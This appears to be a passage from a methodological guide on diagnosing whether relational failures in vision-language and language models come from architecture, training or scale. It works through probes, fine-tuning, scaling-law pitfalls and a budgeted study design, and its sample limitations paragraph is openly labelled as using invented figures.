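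Poor training can imitate several results in the right-hand column, so a diagnosis usually takes more than one test.

### A skill that hardly improved with size

BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, is a good example because its developers ran several of these tests on the same failure. Each object consists of 10 to 15 joined cubes, and the model sees it in two computer-rendered views from opposite sides. In one of the thirteen tasks, the model must report the number of cubes in each of twelve colours, and an answer counts only if all twelve numbers are right. Thirty people tried one object each, and 28 (93.3%) succeeded. The best of 16 models scored 7.2%.

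Exact match makes this gap look larger, but the individual counts were poor too. When answering directly, the twelve models with downloadable weights gave the exact count for only 32.5% of the colours present. Their exact match would rise only to 20.9% if every count within one block of the truth were accepted. The four frontier models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 1 to 6%, though newer models may do better.

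From 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, the Qwen3.5 family's scores rose by 18 to 42 points on six tasks, such as counting distinct colours or judging whether an object fits into a container. Scores on the other seven tasks changed by at most 6.4 points. One of these, per-colour counting, went from 0% to 3.0%, so a curve fitted to these sizes would put its error floor near 97%.

Per-colour counting tests binding, not a relation between two objects. Colour is an attribute of each block, and the model has to keep every count attached to the right colour while matching up two views. BedBench also has relational tasks, such as finding how two objects differ, but its developers did not run the most informative tests on them. The case is therefore more useful as an example of method than as evidence about relations.

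### Looking for the answer inside the model

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. A connector then converts these vectors into input for the language model. If a probe can read the answer from the vectors at a given stage, the model has not lost the answer before that stage.

The BedBench developers began with simple probes that averaged the encoder's vectors over each view, and trained them on about 80 objects at a time. For Qwen3.5-27B, these probes recovered all twelve counts for only 1.5% of objects, which suggested that the information was missing. A similar probe with 900 objects recovered 21.0%. A probe with attention, which could weight the patches differently instead of averaging them, recovered 61.7% after training on 800 objects. The same kind of probe recovered 65.0% from the connector's output, while the language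 model, which receives that output as input, got 3.0% right.

At the connector, the attention probe recovered 28.0% with 200 training objects, 49.7% with 400 and 65.0% with 800, and the curve was still rising. A low probe score therefore means little if more training data would still improve it.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, found that the type of probe can matter even more. They hid one small target, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 other objects and trained probes to name its colour and shape. A probe had to be right both before and after the researchers changed the target, so guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time. Probes that read a single vector for the whole image scored at most 3.5%. A probe that learned which patches to attend to scored 93.5%, and one that received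 the target's location scored 99.3%. Averaging explains much of the gap, because a change that affects 2 of 500 patches moves the average by 0.4% as much as it moves those patches, and the other objects add variation of their own.

A probe can also be too strong. A large enough network could learn almost any visual relation from raw pixels, even if the pixels don't represent the relation in a usable form. BedBench's attention probe must do some of the counting itself, so its 65.0% shows that a small network can work out the counts from the language model's input, but not that the input already contains them as numbers.

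Probes can also memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for probes of language models. They gave each word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, so that a probe could do well only by memorizing words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) restates the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

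For spatial relations, one could give each pair of object types a fixed random answer, such as "left" for every picture of a cup and a plate. If a probe scored 95% on the real relation and 90% on this control, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 95% would be weak evidence.

However, low control accuracy can come from the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) avoids control tasks by using a single linear layer and testing it only on words that were not in its training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This number is high if the probe needs many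 examples or a complicated rule.

A simpler control shuffles all the labels and retrains the probe, which should then do no better than chance on new examples. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) uses both this control and a blank image to study questions that models got wrong after the researchers added another spatial option. A linear probe still recovered the true relation with 99.8% accuracy. When a blank image replaced the picture, accuracy fell to 13.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the probe was not reading the answer from the prompt. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to chance. The relation was present in the activations, but this does not establish that the models ever use it. Testing that would require altering the relevant part of the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

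Some probes find little information about relations. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that colour became readable in CLIP's last two layers, but probes for spatial relations scored far below a word-based baseline at every layer.

### Left and right: lost, or out of reach

Both outcomes can occur in the same model. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) studied ten CLIP-type models, which score how well a caption fits an image by taking the inner product of the caption's vector and the image's vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The study used photographs of two household objects from the set of 412 on which Kamath and colleagues had found no benefit from scale.

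They compared each photograph with its mirror image, which swaps left and right but keeps the objects. If z is the photograph's vector and z′ the mirror image's, one can split z into two parts:

z⁺ = (z + z′)/2

z⁻ = (z − z′)/2

A photograph and its mirror image have the same z⁺, so any linear probe that tells them apart must use z⁻. Probes on z⁻ told left from right with 77 to 99% accuracy. But when the models had to match a caption to either the photograph or its mirror image, the words "left" and "right" had no reliable effect, and accuracy was 47 to 51%. All three sizes of SigLIP 2 stayed within one percentage point of 50%.

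Bad wording could have caused the failure, so the researchers searched a million captions for a better pair. On new photographs, the best pair still did about as well as chance on nine of the ten models and reached 68% on the tenth. In most of these models the relation was present, but the captions' vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions.

Cut-out objects on a plain background gave a different result. Here the researchers rotated the arrangement by quarter turns without turning the objects. Probes could detect almost perfectly from the image's single vector whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but on nine of the ten models they could not identify which object was on which side. The separate patches still held the full answer 81 to 99% of the time, so the models had lost it when combining the patches.

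To check that the probes were strong enough, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou planted an artificial signal as strong as the one they were looking for. Three kinds of nonlinear probe recovered it at least 97.8% of the time, which makes their failure to find the real signal much more convincing. On cluttered everyday photographs, probes of the single vector were also near chance, while a measure based on the patches reached 72 to 75%. A similar loss of information might explain the poor spatial scores in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, which also used everyday photographs.

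### Fine-tuning on the missing skill

Fine-tuning tests more directly whether a design can express a skill. The BedBench developers trained the language part of Qwen3.5-27B on 800 new objects from the same generator and left the image encoder and connector unchanged. Exact match on the benchmark's own objects rose from 3.0% to 68.6%.

The flat scaling curve does not show a representational limit, because it gives the error after ordinary training. That error is e*(N), the lowest error the design could reach at that size, plus whatever error training failed to remove. At 27 billion parameters the total was 97%. Fine-tuning changed only the parameter values, not the model's size or design, and the error fell to 31.4%. So e*(N) is no higher than about 31% at that size, and at least two thirds of the original error came from training. The larger Qwen models probably had little more training than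 the small ones in counting coloured blocks across two views.

Size could still matter, because the result also fits capacity competition: extra training would restore the skill even if more common skills had crowded it out. One could check by mixing the new examples with ordinary training data and seeing whether other skills get worse. The developers tested the fine-tuned model on three other colour tasks, and it improved on all of them, but they did not test unrelated skills. The improvement was also fairly narrow. When asked which colours were most common, which follows directly from the counts, the model was right only 35.0% of the time.

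Failed fine-tuning is weaker evidence than successful fine-tuning, because another method might have worked. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true relation. Even when every caption stated one, the models told left from right no better than chance. Their text encoders gave "left" and "right" captions almost the same vector (cosine similarity 0.987, where 1 means the same direction). Putting each example's left-right reversal into the same batch should reward the model for telling the two apart, but it did not help.

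Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite other researchers who used reversed examples to raise a CLIP model's accuracy on left and right from 49% to 56% or 57%. Small encoders also learned the relation on simple artificial data. The failed runs could therefore be due to the design, the amount of data or the training method.

### Presenting the same input differently

If a model succeeds when the same content comes in another form, it can do at least part of the task. BedBench tested this by redrawing each object's blocks as separate flat tiles, with the same colours and the same correct answer. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B's exact match rose from 3.0% on the original views to 52.4% on the tiles. In most of the remaining errors, the model's only mistake was reporting one gold block as yellow. Counting gold and yellow as the same colour raises the scores to 6.0% for the original views and 89.8%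 for the tiles.

So the model can keep separate counts for many colours when it sees each block once. In the original views it reported an average of 14.9 blocks when the true average was 11.4, perhaps because it counted some blocks in both views. Using tiles removes the hidden blocks, the second view and the three-dimensional shape together, so the test does not show which of these caused the errors.

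When the developers asked about one colour at a time, the models got 33.2% of the present colours right, compared with 32.5% when they reported all twelve together. They also reported blocks of absent colours more often, and the combined answers were never completely right. Having to give twelve numbers at once was therefore not the main difficulty.

A table's layout can determine which relation a model gets right. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models tables of 256 cells as plain text. They wrote out each table both row by row, with the column names listed once at the top, and column by column, with each name next to its values. The questions had the form "What is the salary of the employee named Bob?", so the model had to stay in Bob's row and find the salary column.

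With 64 rows and 4 columns, the models were 42 to 54 points more accurate when the table was in rows than when it was in columns. With 4 rows and 64 columns, they were 35 to 59 points more accurate when it was in columns. The type of mistake also reversed. On wide tables in rows, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B gave a value from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4% of the time. On tall tables in columns, it found the right column 77% of the time and the right row 7%.

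The model can connect values to column names, and to other values in the same row, when the related items are close together in the text. A researcher who used only wide tables written in rows might miss the first ability, and one who used only tall tables written in columns might miss the second. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues wrote tables column by column but moved all the column names to the top. Accuracy was 6.0%, compared with 36.4% when the names were next to their values.

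The hard part seems to be matching positions across long lists, such as the 37th name with the 37th value. That difficulty could come from the model's size or its design. The study tests no large models and identifies no mechanism, so it does not show which.

A new format can also reveal the answer. When the BedBench developers turned the question about the total number of blocks into multiple choice, with the correct answer always in the middle, accuracy rose by 39 points on average. One model scored 100% without any images. Repeating a presentation test without the image is a simple way to catch this.

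### Letting the model write out steps

Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more rounds of computation without more parameters. In experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, this was enough to make the smallest Gemma model match scenes by pattern. With pictures, it can also make answers worse, because the model may write down a mistake and then build on it.

On BedBench, step-by-step thinking raised average accuracy at counting distinct colours by 13.9 points, probably because a model can list the colours as it goes. It lowered accuracy at counting the total number of blocks by 8.9 points and barely changed accuracy at per-colour counting (0.7% to 1.0%). Even with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, two of the largest models averaged 19.8% on the total, compared with 37.4% when they answered directly. The developers annotated 44 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, and 42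 contained a misreading of the picture.

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, found that prompts to reason step by step consistently lowered performance across 17 models and 13 spatial benchmarks. Even when there was no image, models described visual details that the text made plausible. So if written reasoning does not help with a visual relation, this is poor evidence that the design cannot represent that relation.

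Giving a model correct intermediate steps can help it a great deal. When BedBench's fine-tuned model was given its own colour counts as text and asked again which colours were most common, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 74.2%. On the objects it had counted perfectly, it was right 99.4% of the time from the text but only 40.8% from the images. The model could compare counts and often produce them from the images, but it did not reliably combine the two skills.

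### Swapping a module at equal size

A fair swap replaces one component without changing the parameter count. If a module that compares pairs then succeeds where the ordinary one fails, too few parameters cannot fully explain the failure. The ordinary module might still succeed with more parameters or more examples, which is consistent with the argument for the relation network.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) tests a swap of this kind in language models trained on 10 million words. An ordinary attention head passes on information about the words, whereas a relational head passes on the result of comparing two words, along with a tag for the other word's position. Replacing some ordinary heads with relational ones, while keeping the depth, width and total number of heads the same, raised the best score on a grammar test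 from 68.2% to 70.7%. The gains were largest on structural points such as subject–verb agreement, which depends on two words.

This modestly supports a structural explanation. Making more of the heads relational brought no further gain, and the models also differed in their activation functions, starting values and method of tagging positions. Brasoveanu and colleagues also cite earlier work on web text in which the advantage of relational heads was smaller in larger models, as one would expect if a larger ordinary model can make up the difference.

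*Dynamic Relational Priming Improves Transformer in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) instead gave the ordinary design more parameters. It compared ordinary attention with a form that adapts to each pair of series, in forecasting several related series at once, such as weather measurements. Adding a head to ordinary attention increased its parameters by about 38% but left its error almost the same on three datasets. The pair-specific version had 2 to 4% less error with far fewer added parameters. That advantage is small, and a 38% increase is weak evidence of what ten times as many parameters would do.

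A swap can also lead researchers to credit the wrong component. The main design of Willems and colleagues divides a network into modules whose messages to one another depend on a kind of internal rhythm. When they replaced the rhythm with ordinary matching by content and retrained the network, accuracy hardly changed, so the division into modules was probably what mattered. In their tests, a design that passes information through a few shared slots also handled relations better than the relation network, which compares pairs explicitly. The shared-slot design scored 85.4% on triples, almost nine points higher, with about a third more parameters.

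Mostajabdaveh and Zhou made a swap that adds no parameters at all. They kept each model's weights and stored a second summary of the patches, weighted by horizontal position:

X = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼpⱼ

N is the number of patches, pⱼ is the vector of patch j, and xⱼ runs from −1 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right edge. For "a dog to the left of a sofa", the score is the inner product of X with the vector for "sofa" minus the vector for "dog". Suppose the patches matching "dog" centre on −0.5, those matching "sofa" centre on 0.4, and both match equally strongly. The score is then proportional to 0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.9, and the score for "a sofa to the left of a dog" is proportional to −0.9.

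In a collection of 118,287 photographs, the original models preferred the correct arrangement to the reverse 51 to 53% of the time, compared with 81 to 96% with the new summary. The method makes the stored vectors three times as long and requires first splitting the query into two objects and a relation. But the final score is still a single inner product, so comparing images with text this way does not by itself prevent a model from distinguishing left from right.

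### Shrinking the task

A model that is too small for a task should succeed on a small enough version of it. Suppose each scene has one object on the left and one on the right, each in one of four colours and one of three shapes. There are 12 × 12 = 144 possible scenes, and a network with 100,000 parameters has far more than it needs to store a yes-or-no answer for each. If the network cannot fit even its training examples, it is not failing because it is too small.

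A code that adds up attributes, like the one in the red cube and blue sphere example, would fail this test. If position is another attribute, "cube on the left, sphere on the right" and "sphere on the left, cube on the right" both become cube + sphere + left + right. Even if trained on only those two scenes, a system that uses this code would never exceed 50% accuracy on whether the cube is on the left.

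Bad training settings can produce the same result. Willems and colleagues also used SQOOP, a test of whether one of 36 objects stands in a given spatial relation to another. The relation network and a plain convolutional network did not train reliably until the researchers tuned the training settings. Their own design stayed at 50% on SQOOP in all five runs when they removed a component that lets each module give more weight to part of the image. The reduced design scored 96.3% on pairs in Sort-of-CLEVR, so it could represent relations between two objects. One should therefore try several learning rates and random starts before blaming the architecture.

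A large network can fit a small task by memorizing it, without learning the relation, so a test should hold back some combinations of objects from training. On SQOOP, every design was almost perfect on familiar pairs of objects. When each first object had appeared with only one partner in training, the best design scored 72.9% on new pairs and the next best scored 67.8%. With four partners per object, the best reached 96.3% without additional parameters.

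Shrinking a task can also hide a problem that appears only at full size. A network that stores a template for every arrangement of objects could pass a test with two positions, though nobody could build one large enough for ten. So after a success, one should add objects one at a time and record the size of the smallest network that still fits the data. If that size grows slowly, a larger model may be enough, but if each added object multiplies it by a similar factor, no model of practical size will manage the full task.

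## What a limited compute budget can show

Tests on a single model can often locate a failure, but larger models are needed to find out whether it shrinks with scale. The most informative sizes also need the most compute, so many studies don't include them.

### What a training run costs

Training a Transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is about 6ND. A common rule, drawn from the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N. The cost is then

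6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Training a model with ten times as many parameters therefore takes a hundred times as much compute. Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, as many as training 10,000 models with 10 million parameters each. The figures in the table are for one GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a good rate for a recent data-centre chip.

| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU time for one run |
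|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 30 seconds |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 50 minutes |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 hours |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 8,300 hours |

As an earlier example showed, two error curves can agree at small model sizes and differ clearly only at 10 billion parameters. Training one model of each size to tell the curves apart would use 99% of the compute on the largest model.

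Few academic groups can do this. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed AI researchers at universities and found that they could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. Of those who answered, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 17% reported pretraining models with less than a billion parameters. On four GPUs, the billion-parameter run in the table takes about 21 hours and the 10-billion-parameter run about 87 days. The survey circulated by word of mouth and on social media in April 2024, so its respondents may not be typical.

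Small runs take more GPU time than the formula suggests because a small model does not keep a GPU fully busy. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 320 GPU-hours for a model with 14 million parameters and 5,700 for one with a billion. These figures are close to those for Pythia, a public model family in which every size is trained on the same amount of text. With equal text, the formula predicts a 71-fold difference in GPU time, but the actual difference was 18-fold.

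### Limits that researchers acknowledge

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, asked whether a model trained on the same content in several forms learns it once or separately for each form. They made up to eight copies of a vocabulary and wrote each passage in one of them, as if one language had several alphabets. With more copies, the models learned more slowly and had higher final error. This held at six model sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters.

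The experiments took at least 2,000 GPU-days, about 1,800 of them for one set of runs at a billion parameters. Even so, Howe and Wingate acknowledge that the effect may vanish in larger models. They also tried a remedy that rewards a model for representing the same text similarly in two alphabets. The remedy removed about 84% of the extra error with eight alphabets but made no measurable difference with two. They tested it only at 14.7 million parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models would need or benefit from it.

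Another of their results does not depend on larger models. The extra error disappeared when they gave every copy of a word the same starting vector. The design can therefore share what it learns across alphabets, even though ordinary training does not lead it to do so. One success in a small model is enough to show that a design can do something, but we can infer little about larger models from a small one's failure.

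Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 public models on a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, without training any. The models tracked four letters as they swapped places between boxes, and wrote down the arrangement after every swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the model's answer followed from the replacement. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed from the replacement 16 to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97 to 100% of the time at 14 billion.

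Xin lists several limits. The largest models were already near 100%, so the data cannot show whether reliance on written steps would fall again in models that can do the task without them. Model families differ in training data and design as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The largest models had to be quantized, or stored with fewer bits per parameter, to fit on the GPU. When Xin quantized a 4-billion-parameter model, its reliance fell from 91% to 87%, so quantization probably made the trend look slightly weaker. Xin also tried to measure the effect of training data, but none of the eight OLMo 2 models could do the task well enough, and Xin lacked the compute to run the 13-billion-parameter versions.

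### Errors that small budgets invite

A fixed collection of text becomes less adequate as models grow. In a second experiment, Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on about 1.5 billion tokens of English and Chinese Wikipedia. At twenty tokens per parameter, the smallest model would need 1.7 billion tokens and the largest 12.4 billion. Howe and Wingate therefore make no claims about larger bilingual models. In a study of relations, undertrained large models could produce a flat curve of performance against model size that looks like a representational limit.

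Tuning causes subtler errors in comparisons between model sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, using random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations brought a model within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such combination 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% of the time at the larger.

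The scaling curves depended strongly on how many settings the researchers tried at each model size. With 4 settings, no regular curve was visible, and with 16 they could not fit one reliably. With 64, the curve was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Poor tuning can bias the comparison towards either hypothesis. If the small models are badly tuned and the large ones well tuned, the benefit of size looks larger than it is. If every model uses settings that suit the smallest, performance may seem not to improve with size, as happened at first with the deeper models in Minegishi and colleagues' analogy experiments.

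Training one model per size is risky too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random starts, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did badly. With one run per size, a researcher could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump by chance.

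The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, and the first successes appeared at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded. Single-layer networks never succeeded on the longer numbers at any width tested. That looks like a limit of one-layer networks, but telling such a limit from bad luck takes many runs. If 30% of runs succeed at some size, a single run will fail 70% of the time, while ten runs will all fail only 3% of the time. Even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

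Researchers can also get many runs with less compute. Zhao, Qin and colleagues reset the last layers of existing models to random values 80 times and trained each version further. On a multiple-choice test, the 0.5-billion-parameter versions split into two groups, but the 1.5-billion-parameter versions did not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differ only in their random start. These models need no new training.

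A study can also have too few test questions. Testing whether relations improve more slowly than attributes requires comparing two improvements, which takes four scores. If each score is around 70% and comes from 200 questions, the difference between the improvements has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a difference of less than about 13 points could be due to chance. With 5,000 questions per score, that threshold falls to about 2.5 points. Adding questions takes little compute when a program writes them.

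A short range of model sizes barely constrains the error floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but had very different floors.

This affected their comparison of two Transformer designs, one that rescales activations before each main block and one that rescales them after. When they let each design have its own floor, rescaling after seemed to win at sizes beyond those tested. When they assumed a shared floor, rescaling before stayed ahead. The fitting assumptions alone could likewise make one design appear to have a lower floor on relations. It is safer to compare designs at or near the sizes trained.

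### Cheaper substitutes

A *model ladder* is a series of small models with the same design and training data as a larger target model. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for four lengths of time each. They predicted the loss on the correct answers from model size and the amount of training data, then predicted accuracy from that loss. The 16 runs took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. At the rate assumed above, that is still about 3,600 GPU-hours.

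The predictions for both targets were within 2 points on four of eight tasks, and the average error overall was about 4 points. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where scores fluctuated late in training or the test had few questions. A ladder could predict each attribute and relational field separately, as long as the small models do better than chance. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the full text of each answer helps, because models can answer with a letter such as "B" only once they have several billion parameters.

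Some skills don't follow such a regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that linear scaling laws fit closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. One should therefore check that a ladder correctly predicts a model size left out of the fit before trusting it further.

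Public model families let a small compute budget cover a wider range of model sizes, because testing a model takes much less compute than training one. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to read a token, so a fully used GPU could run a 10-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each in under ten minutes. But most families have only three to five models, which may differ in more than size.

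Combining many model families gives more data points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 public models from 21 families. Families differ in how efficiently they turn training compute into ability, so the researchers compared models by standard benchmark scores rather than by compute. Three combinations of these scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves that predict other skills from these combinations, using the 47 models with the least training compute. They tested the curves on the other 30 models.

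In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues also published predictions for future models. These held up well on 20 models released by September, including one with 405 billion parameters. A well-chosen set of 12 models gave much the same results as the original 47.

Such a fit could show whether relational accuracy rises with general ability, but not whether size, data or design caused the rise. In the fitted curve, the error also eventually falls to zero, so one would have to add an error floor to the formula to look for a representational limit.

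Transferring settings tuned on a small model makes the large runs fairer. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes as the layers get wider. A set of rules called maximal update parameterization, or μP, keeps the best base learning rate roughly constant by adjusting each part of the network. For example, if a network is eight times as wide as the one used for tuning, its main weight matrices get an eighth of the learning rate. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that the method's developers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

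The rules work best when only width changes. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings tuned on a 12-layer network worked for wider image classifiers of similar depth but not for a much deeper one. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes transfer across depth as partly unsettled. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best peak learning rate is also lower for longer training runs, and larger models train for longer under the 20-token rule. A new relational component might need its own scaling rule.

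*Item response scaling laws* reduce the number of test questions. They come from the theory behind adaptive exams, in which each question has a difficulty z and each test-taker has an ability θ. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used a version in which

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

Here d measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With d = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Once researchers have estimated d and z from earlier models' answers, they can give a new model only the most informative questions. Ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so researchers can estimate a scaling curve from a few questions per model.

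Truong and colleagues tried this on 6,612 saved versions of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. They wanted to use small models to predict which mixtures would be best at a billion parameters. With 50 questions per benchmark, the method matched or beat traditional fits on seven of ten benchmarks. It failed on the other three, where the questions were too similar in difficulty to distinguish between models.

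The method reduces the amount of testing but not of training, and it needs earlier answers to estimate difficulty, which a new benchmark doesn't have. For relations, one should also estimate relational and attribute ability separately, because a single ability score assumes that the two rise together. This formula has no error floor either, since it lets every error fall to zero as ability grows.

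### A study for 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a group has 1,000 GPU-hours at the rate assumed above, or about ten days on four GPUs. It should first try probes and fine-tuning on an existing model, which may explain the failure with much less compute. If they don't explain it, the group could train small language models on ordinary text mixed with written descriptions of generated scenes.

Each description gives the heights of eight objects as three-digit numbers. Every relational question has an attribute version, in which fixed numbers replace all the heights but one:

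| Arity | Relational question | Attribute version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Is A taller than B? | Is A taller than 450? |
| 3 | Is A's height between B's and C's? | Is A's height between 300 and 450? |
| 4 | Do A's and B's heights add up to more than C's and D's? | Does A's height plus 120 come to more than 310 plus 240? |

Both versions require the same arithmetic and allow the same two answers, so the main difference is how many objects the model has to use. The two versions should appear equally often in training, with "yes" and "no" equally common. The test needs about 5,000 questions of each kind, about scenes not used in training. A separate set should vary the number of objects in the scene while keeping arity fixed.

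The group would compare an ordinary Transformer with one in which a component that compares pairs replaces some of the attention heads, at the same parameter count. It could divide the budget like this:

| Parameters | Tuning runs per design | Final runs per design | GPU-hours for both designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 256 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 million | 64 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 million | 32 | 10 | 70 |
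| 300 million | 8 | 10 | 270 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 3 | 500 |

This adds up to about 855 GPU-hours. Even if the smallest runs take ten times as long as the formula predicts, they add only about 40 hours. The two largest sizes should have the same number of layers so the group can use the μP rules to transfer settings between them, with a lower learning rate for the longer training. About 90 more hours would cover extra runs at 100 million and 300 million parameters with three times as many relational examples.

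Before starting the billion-parameter runs, the group should write down its predictions. For each kind of question, it would fit two curves to the results from the four smaller sizes, one with an error floor and one without, and record the prediction from each for a billion parameters. It should also define in advance what counts as catching up and what counts as stuck. A relation might count as catching up if its accuracy comes within 5 points of the attribute version's, and as stuck if its error falls by less than a tenth while the attribute version's error at least halves. Xin similarly set the score at which a model counted as capable before looking at the large models' results.

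| Result | Favours |
|---|---|
| In the ordinary design, relational error keeps falling, the relation catches up, and the billion-parameter runs match the curve without a floor | Scale |
| The share of successful runs rises with size until nearly all succeed | Scale |
| The ordinary design is stuck at every size, even on its training examples, while the pairwise design succeeds at the same sizes | Structure |
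| The ordinary design succeeds on pairs but is stuck on triples at every size, and extra relational examples do not help | Structure, for triples |
| Relational error falls slowly, and the billion-parameter runs fit both curves | Neither |
| Larger models handle higher arities, but every model still fails at some arity | Neither, because the failure moves |
| Both designs fail at every size | Neither, because the task may be too hard, the training poor or the limit shared |

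If extra relational examples close the gap at the same model size, this is evidence against a representational limit, but it does not show that a larger model would succeed with the original data. If the pairwise design does better, a state-trace plot can help show whether the gain is specific to relations. Even the clearest evidence for structure would apply only up to a billion parameters, since a skill can appear suddenly in a larger model.

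### Wording the limitations

"Scale does not fix relational failures" would claim too much, whatever this study found. If the relational error had stayed nearly level, the limitations paragraph might read as follows, with invented figures:

We trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Across this range, the ordinary design's error on three-object questions fell from 41% to 38%, while its error on the matching one-object questions fell from 30% to 4%. A pairwise design of the same size reached 9% on the three-object questions. We tuned each design separately up to 300 million parameters and reused the settings at 1 billion, where we trained three models per design. These results do not establish an error floor, because a larger model, more data or a different training method might still succeed. We did not test models that read images.

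The opposite result needs the same restraint:

The ordinary design's error on three-object questions fell from 41% at 10 million parameters to 12% at 1 billion. We did not test whether it keeps falling in larger models, or whether error also falls with scale on questions about four or more objects.
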